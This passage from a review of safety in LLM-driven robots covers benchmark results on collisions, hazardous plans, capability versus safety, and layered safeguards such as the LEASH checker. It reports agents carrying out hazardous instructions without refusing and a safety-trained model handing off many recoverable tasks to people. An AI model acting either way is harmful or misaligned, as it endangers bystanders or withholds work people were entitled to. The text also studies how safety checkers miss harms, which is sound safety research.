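The success rate was similar in both conditions, at 91.3% and 94.1%. But safe success fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and the average number of collisions per episode rose from 3.3 to 40.7. About 84% of the collisions happened while the model was computing its next action.

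The 0.7% figure reflects a very strict rule. Stepping in water counts as a safety event even though it doesn't affect the robot, and a single long contact can count as several collisions. The simulated pedestrians also follow scripts, while real people would often walk around a stopped robot.

The most serious events did not become more common when the simulator kept running. Every failed episode ended with a vehicle hitting the robot. This happened 25 times with the simulator paused and 17 times with it running, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

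Slower models generally had more collisions. Averaged over three levels of crowding, Claude Sonnet 5 took 4.9 seconds per response and had 19.6 collisions per episode, while Grok 4.6 took 40.4 seconds and had 59.5. Inkling took 26 seconds per response but had only 21.9 collisions, because it chose long moves and so needed few decisions.

Broader evaluations are also starting to include safety. According to 智东西, BAAI proposed a safety standard for robots around people in November 2026 and announced a contest that will assess safety alongside task performance.

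### From known failures to hazards

The failures described in earlier sections could be dangerous in some settings. The table separates what researchers have observed from what is only a reasonable inference.

| Failure | Observed result | Inferred danger |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a task done too early | Unfinished tasks in EmbodiedBench, with no recorded harm | A stove stays on and starts a fire |
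| Not stopping when finished | A physical robot spoiled a finished tower | The arm hits a person who reaches for the finished work |
| Assuming that a commanded movement happened | A physical robot got stuck in a doorway, with no reported injury | A robot that has not turned as far as it reports drives down a staircase |
| Losing track of objects | A refrigerator stayed open in simulation | The robot hands someone a pan that is still hot |
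| Reacting slowly | Collisions with simulated pedestrians, and a burnt egg in simulation | The robot hits or trips a real pedestrian |

No injuries to people have been observed. The clearest physical harm so far is the damage GPT-6 Astra did to equipment in one team's hardware trials, though no evidence links that damage to a specific one of these five failures.

A robot needs to know how far along a task is so that it doesn't stop too early or too late. Hansen and Xu tested this by having Gemini Robotics ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of progress. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing, and outperformed competing models. Many of its errors may be harmless, such as confusing 50% complete with 70%. Mistaking 90% for 100% is more serious if the last step is turning off the gas.

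**Remembering earlier events.** When Cui and colleagues removed the earlier images from EmbodiSafety's sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 57.4% to 43.1%. Showing those images in the wrong order lowered the score by almost the same amount. Safe decisions can therefore depend on knowing what happened and when. For example, a pan can look the same hot or cold, so an agent may need to remember whether it was recently heated. The results show that the model made worse decisions, but not that those decisions caused injuries.

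**Checking the result of a movement.** The link between failing to check a movement's result and causing harm is mostly inferred, because simulators usually carry out commands accurately. Tests on physical robots could measure this link directly by blocking a wheel or limiting a turn and recording whether the agent notices before it moves on.

### Whether more capable models behave more safely

A weak agent can be harmless because it fails at dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones. In SafeAgentBench, neither CoELA nor a design called Lota-Bench refused any of the plain hazardous instructions. CoELA carried out 16% of them and Lota-Bench 60%, by the simulator's check. Making CoELA better at household tasks would make it more dangerous unless it also learned to refuse.

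*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this relationship with a text-only benchmark called DESPITE. In one task, the model has to put down a knife near a child. Either the table or a drawer meets the goal, but only the drawer is safe. A program checks each plan against danger conditions that the model doesn't see. The full benchmark has 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison covers 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones.

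Let *F* be the share of tasks for which a model produces a workable plan, and let *A* be the share in which it avoids the danger, whether or not its plan works. In the results, the share of tasks planned both workably and safely is close to the product of the two:

safe plans ≈ *F* × *A*

dangerous but workable plans ≈ *F* × (1 − *A*)

Suppose a model avoids danger half the time. If its planning success rate rises from 20% to 100%, its safe plans and its dangerous plans both rise from 10% to 50% of tasks.

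Open-weight models roughly followed this pattern as they got larger. Among 18 of them, a tenfold increase in size went with a 26.8-point increase in *F* but only 4.5 points in *A*. The proprietary Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, yet about 28% of its plans were dangerous.

Some advanced models also appear to be safer. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger in 71% to 81% of DESPITE tasks, while no open-weight model exceeded 57%. In ASIMOV-2.0, more reasoning helped every model on the physical-limits test. In EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5's decisions on sequences were fully correct 61.5% of the time, against 26.9% for the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

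But the newest model is not always the safest, as GPT-5.5 scored 60.9% on those sequences, slightly above the newer GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning also takes time, and agents can collide with things while the model is computing. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, these collisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1 per episode, while collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9.

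Safety training can help more than general capability, though it may make a model too cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 examples, its approval of harmful requests fell to zero, but the share of recoverable failures it handed over to a person rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which tests eight VLAs, also reports a tension between safety and the ability to generalize.

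Training can make an agent both safer and more useful, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues trained the same small model to navigate, using demonstrations and its own practice runs. Its success rate rose from 25% to 87.5%, and its collisions fell from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 m of progress. The test covered only 16 routes, each run twice, but the gains are large.

More capable models seem better at recognizing danger when they have time to think, but the evidence doesn't support relying on capability alone for safety. A model that plans better but overlooks the same hazards will carry out more of its dangerous plans.

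### How much independent safeguards can do

Independent safeguards, such as force limits, collision avoidance and emergency stops, don't require the general model to recognize a danger. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety while lower-level systems handle collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover.

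These safeguards are easiest to justify for physical contact, because they can react much faster than a general model. A robot moving at 0.5 m per second travels 2.5 m during a 5-second model call, while a local controller that reacts in 0.02 seconds can begin to brake after 1 cm. RT-Safe has no such controller, so its collision figures don't measure how a robot with one would perform.

Stopping is not always safe. In RT-Safe, most collisions happened while the robot stood still waiting for the model, so an emergency stop could not have prevented them. The robot would have needed to step aside. A robot that freezes on a crossing or while holding a hot pan over someone's lap can also be dangerous.

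Force and collision limits don't cover harm that comes from what an object is. An arm can lower a phone into water gently, without hitting anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that robots also need a separate check on the meaning of each action. Their system, LEASH, adds three checks:

1. Before planning starts, it reviews the user's request together with the current camera images.
2. Before each action, it reviews what the model proposes to do.
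3. Before an operation that may be irreversible, such as pouring or opening the gripper, it checks again.

At each point, a separate model gives the request or action a safety score from 0 to 1, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a set threshold. If LEASH rejects an action, the general model looks again and makes a new plan.

SafeAgentBench tested an earlier version of this idea, in which a GPT-4 filter inspected each planned step and halted the agent if it judged the step unsafe. The filter did not improve safety much without impairing planning. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticizes systems that only block actions, because a household robot often needs to remove the hazard and finish the task.

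LEASH lowered the harm rate for all six general models and mostly preserved task completion. Four of the models caused no harm on the physical robot, but with only one run of each of the 13 physical tasks, a model with a true harm rate of about 20% could also have caused none. The same researchers built LEASH and designed the benchmark, so LEASH needs testing on hazards chosen by other people.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first model. Suppose a general model proposes a harmful action in 20% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If the checker's misses are unrelated to how hard a hazard is to see, harm falls to 2% of tasks. But the harmful actions that reach the checker are those whose danger the general model overlooked, perhaps because the hazard is hard to see. If the checker misses half of those, harm falls only to 10%. LEASH's checks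 use the same cameras and written safety policy as the general model, so they are likely to share some of its mistakes.

With independent safeguards, preventing crushing or high-speed collisions can therefore depend much less on the general model's judgment. These safeguards are less effective against dangers such as medicine within a child's reach or a hot pan that looks cool. LEASH can catch some of these dangers, but only because another model judges what the cameras show.
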